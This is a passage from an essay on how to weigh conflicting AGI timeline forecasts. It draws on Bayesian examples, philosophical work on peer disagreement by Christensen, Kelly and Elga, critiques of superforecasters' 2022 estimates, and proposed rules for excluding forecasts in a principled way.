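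A method can also have a known tendency to give low answers. Suppose an unreliable method gives them 95 percent of the time instead of half the time. One low answer should then cut the chance that the method is reliable to about 21 percent and lower the reader's probability from 80 percent to 69 percent, rather than to 63 percent. The reader's probability would stay at 80 percent only if the method had no chance of being reliable.

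Whether a reader stays above the ten percent floor depends as much on their starting probability as on the method. In the original example, a reader who starts at 15 percent falls to 7 percent after one low answer, and a reader must start above about 21 percent to stay above ten. But the example uses yes-or-no answers, which are more drastic than real forecasts. Davidson gives AGI by 2036 an 8 percent chance rather than ruling it out, so his forecast should move most readers less than the example suggests.

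### Grounds outside the dispute

The 50 percent in the example was an assumption. In practice, a reader has to judge how reliable a method or forecaster is, and philosophers disagree about what the reader may use to make that judgment.

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, David Christensen defended a principle he called Independence. Under this principle, when you decide how much someone else's belief should change your own, you should judge that person without relying on the reasoning behind your own belief. The principle is meant to stop people from dismissing disagreement by arguing that they are right and so anyone who disagrees must be wrong.

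Christensen's principle allows people to become suspicious because of a disagreement. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Each should lose a lot of confidence in their answer. Now suppose one of them worked it out on paper, checked it several times with a calculator and got $43 every time, while the other claims to have been just as careful and still got $45. Christensen agreed that the first friend can remain fairly confident. Two people this careful are very unlikely to disagree, so something odd has happened. The first friend knows that they themselves aren't joking, drunk or pretending to check, but can't be as sure about the other.

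The first friend could have written down this whole argument before seeing the bill, because it doesn't depend on the answer being $43. A reader can check whether a reason for rejecting a forecast is independent of the answer in the same way. Someone could point out an error in the code without knowing the forecast, but they would need to know the forecast to object that it ignores how close AGI is.

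Christensen used almanacs to explain when repeated disagreement should count against someone. Suppose 99 percent of almanacs are right 98 percent of the time, the rest are right only 1 percent of the time, and you have excellent reason to think yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one true-or-false claim, and the almanacs' mistakes are unrelated, your confidence in that claim should fall from 98 to about 60 percent. But after three straight contradictions, the stranger's almanac is more than 99 percent likely to be a bad one, and you can go back to trusting yours on all three claims.

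AI timelines differ from the almanac case in two ways. The almanacs' claims were largely independent of one another, whereas a forecaster who gives low probabilities for 2030, 2036 and 2050 may be disagreeing about only one thing, such as how much larger models will help. You also had special reason to trust your own almanac, but no forecaster has a comparable reason to trust their own method, since none of these methods has a record of forecasting AGI correctly.

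Thomas Kelly argued in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that what a person should believe depends both on the original evidence and on what others concluded from it. On this Total Evidence View, grounds for discounting someone's opinion can come from within the dispute as well as from outside it. He described a seminar in which another student at first seems as capable as you. Over the term you often disagree, and the student's arguments seem flimsy and their replies to objections weak. Kelly thought you could reasonably stop regarding the student as an equal, even though your only grounds come from the questions you disagree about. By the same reasoning, someone who studied the brain comparison in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's paper and found it badly mistaken could trust their forecast less.

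That seems right, because otherwise a reader would have to ignore the arguments themselves, which are often the best evidence available. But a dogmatic reader would also find the arguments flimsy, and Kelly accepted that the two situations may feel the same to the reader. He also thought that other people's disagreement should carry some weight even when they are wrong. In one of his examples, a mathematician finds a correct proof, but every colleague who independently examines it thinks it fails. The mathematician should still become less confident.

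Elga wanted outside grounds because disagreement alone is no evidence that you are the better judge. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn who won. If you were always 70 percent confident of being right when you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would be almost certain that you had the better record, even though you had only compared your friend's answers with your own. A forecaster who counts every low forecast as a mistake builds a record in the same way, without checking it against any outcomes.

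Kelly agreed that no one should follow such a policy in general, but he thought that a person who really had judged the evidence better could reasonably draw that conclusion over time. His argument helps someone decide what to believe privately. It helps much less in choosing a rule for which forecasts to admit, since forecasters on both sides think they have judged the evidence better and the outcome isn't known. Kelly also argued that good evidence need not persuade an opponent. But the claim that every credible method gives at least ten percent is meant to persuade people who don't already accept it, so it needs grounds they can share.

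Sometimes few such grounds exist. In another of Elga's examples, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann judges Beth's reliability on abortion partly by her answers to these related questions, all of which seem wrong to Ann. If Ann sets aside these questions as well as abortion, too little of her moral outlook remains for her to have a definite opinion of Beth's judgment. Elga concluded that Ann doesn't have to treat Beth as an equal or suspend her own view.

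People who disagree about AI timelines often also disagree about a similar set of related questions. These may include how much benchmark scores reveal, whether the brain is a useful guide to the computation AI needs, whether AI can speed up its own development, and whether factories and robots will hold it back. Each side can then judge the other unreliable by pointing to what it sees as mistakes on those questions.

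Kelly objected that Elga's view makes too much depend on the order in which people learn things. If you first discover everything you and a friend disagree about, you may never come to regard the friend as an equal, so you can keep your opinions. Had you discovered the agreements first, you would have regarded the friend as an equal and had to take the disagreements seriously, even though you would end up knowing the same things. Similarly, whether a reader finds *AI 2027* before or after Davidson's report shouldn't change their verdict on Davidson.

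Christensen doubted that the common ground disappears completely, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thought that your reason to change your mind should weaken gradually as the area of disagreement grows, because you have less independent reason to think the other person reliable. His extreme case is a man in a foil hat who thinks nearly everyone is deluded and believes Elvis has confirmed this. If the man disputes almost everything you believe, you have almost nothing neutral left to show that he is as reliable as you, so you needn't change your mind because he disagrees.

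Timeline forecasters have much more in common than Ann and Beth do. They can agree on the price of chips, the results of earlier forecasts, and whether a program works as described. It is therefore premature to reject a low forecast on the grounds that there is no neutral way to assess it.

Philosophers haven't settled whether Independence is correct. Christensen (2018) acknowledged apparent counterexamples to such principles, and *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers several and proposes a revised version. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism*, it is also an open question whether evidence that one may have reasoned badly should change one's belief about the matter itself. But a reader can want something like Independence in a rule meant for both sides without accepting it as a general truth about rational belief.

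### The case against the superforecasters

The superforecasters' low AGI probabilities from 2022 are a useful test because people who expect AGI soon have given specific reasons for treating them as weak evidence. They say the superforecasters made bad predictions about computing power, seem to know little about AI, and were identified through tournaments that were mostly about politics over the next year or two. None of these reasons depends on how low the AGI probabilities were, which is a good start toward showing that the exclusion is principled.

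The strongest complaint is that the predictions about computing failed. The forecast for the cost of the largest training run was too low, which anyone can check without taking a view on AGI. The mistake is also relevant to AI timelines, because companies have made AI more capable partly by spending more on computation.

It is less clear how much this error should lower confidence in the superforecasters' AGI forecasts. With their own inputs, Cotra's model gave a far higher probability of transformative AI than they did when asked directly. Even allowing for the different definitions, they don't seem to have based their AGI forecasts on the cost of computation, so correcting their cost estimates might not have changed those forecasts much. The same standard also has to apply to Metaculus forecasters, who made the opposite mistake and overestimated growth in computing power. Few people would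 exclude their AGI forecasts for that reason alone.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, so the complaint that superforecasters know little about AI is partly fair. But when the Forecasting Research Institute scored experts only on questions in their own fields, they were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and in Steinhardt's contest the AI experts did worse than the professional forecasters. Knowing about AI seems to help sometimes, but this evidence doesn't justify excluding forecasters who know less.

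Whether this complaint is circular depends on how someone measures knowledge of AI. It would be fair to test whether forecasters know how language models work or what they cost to train. But if being knowledgeable means accepting the arguments for short timelines, almost no one who disagrees with short timelines could count as knowledgeable.

These superforecasters were selected for their accuracy on short-range political questions. That is a good reason not to give their AGI forecasts extra weight just because they are superforecasters, but it isn't a reason to think the forecasts are too low. Other people weren't selected for long-range forecasts of technology either. Universities and conferences select AI researchers for their research, and boards choose chief executives to run companies, so a rule that counted only people selected for such forecasts would exclude everyone.

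A better reason for setting the 2022 forecasts aside is that superforecasters gave newer ones in 2026. A rule that uses each source's most recent forecast treats high and low forecasts alike. It also replaces the old number with a new one from similar people, so superforecasters' opinions still count.

Together, the complaints justify a substantial discount but not exclusion. Suppose they persuade a reader who hasn't yet seen the superforecasters' answer that the superforecasters have a 20 percent chance of being reliable, instead of 50. With the other figures from the Bayesian example unchanged, a low answer would move a reader who starts at 80 percent down to 74 instead of 63, and one who starts at 15 percent down to about 11 instead of 7. The discount can therefore determine whether a reader ends up above or below ten percent, which is a good reason to set it before checking how it would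 affect the result.

### What a principled exclusion requires

For a rule excluding forecasts to be principled, the people applying it should fix it in advance, apply it without seeing the forecast, and apply it equally to high and low forecasts. They should also have evidence that forecasts which fail the rule tend to be less accurate.

Reviewers can't fix rules in advance for the best-known forecasts, because everyone interested in the subject already knows roughly what they are. They could still do so for new ones, for example by announcing now that from 2027 they will count only forecasts with published inputs and a stated definition of AGI, and then sticking to this even if it excludes forecasts they like. For older forecasts, they can at least report the pooled figure under every rule they tried.

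It is hard to judge a method without seeing its answer. Deleting the final number from Davidson's report wouldn't be enough, since anyone with his formula and inputs can quickly recalculate it. Reviewers could instead judge how well the same approach works for another technology, such as fusion power. For forecasts by people, an assistant could remove the dates and probabilities from the written explanations before reviewers score them, although the arguments would often reveal whether the forecast was high or low.

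To check that a rule treats high and low forecasts equally, it helps to look for a mirror image of the fault it targets. Many people distrust Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast because multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. That is a reasonable worry, and someone could have raised it without seeing their result. But a forecaster who lists many separate routes to transformative AI, any one of which would be enough, will almost always get a large number. If there are ten unrelated routes and each has only a 7 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

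*1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%*

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the existence of many possible paths to transformative AI was important to his view. He didn't calculate his estimate from these paths, but a reviewer who marks down long chains of necessary steps should be equally suspicious of long lists of alternative paths. In both cases, the main danger is that the steps or paths are less independent than they look.

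Some exclusions are clearly principled. Readers had good reason to stop treating the Forecasting Research Institute's 23 percent share of votes as a probability of rapid progress, because that would have been a mistake whether the share was 2 percent or 92 percent. This exclusion also removed a fairly high forecast.

A rule against priors would treat low and higher forecasts fairly equally, since it would exclude both Davidson's 8 percent and the 20 percent from Laplace's rule. Its weakness is the lack of evidence that ignoring the details of a technology makes forecasts worse. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a trend-extending algorithm that used no knowledge of the subjects. The questions were short-range, so this result doesn't show that simple methods are better for AGI, but it doesn't support excluding them either.

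There is not yet good evidence that any criterion predicts accuracy on long-range questions about AI. The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament is due to resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the results to test whether people who were accurate over the first few years remain accurate over five to eight years, and whether the best forecasters at that range have different views of the more distant future. Those results will come only six years before the end of 2036.
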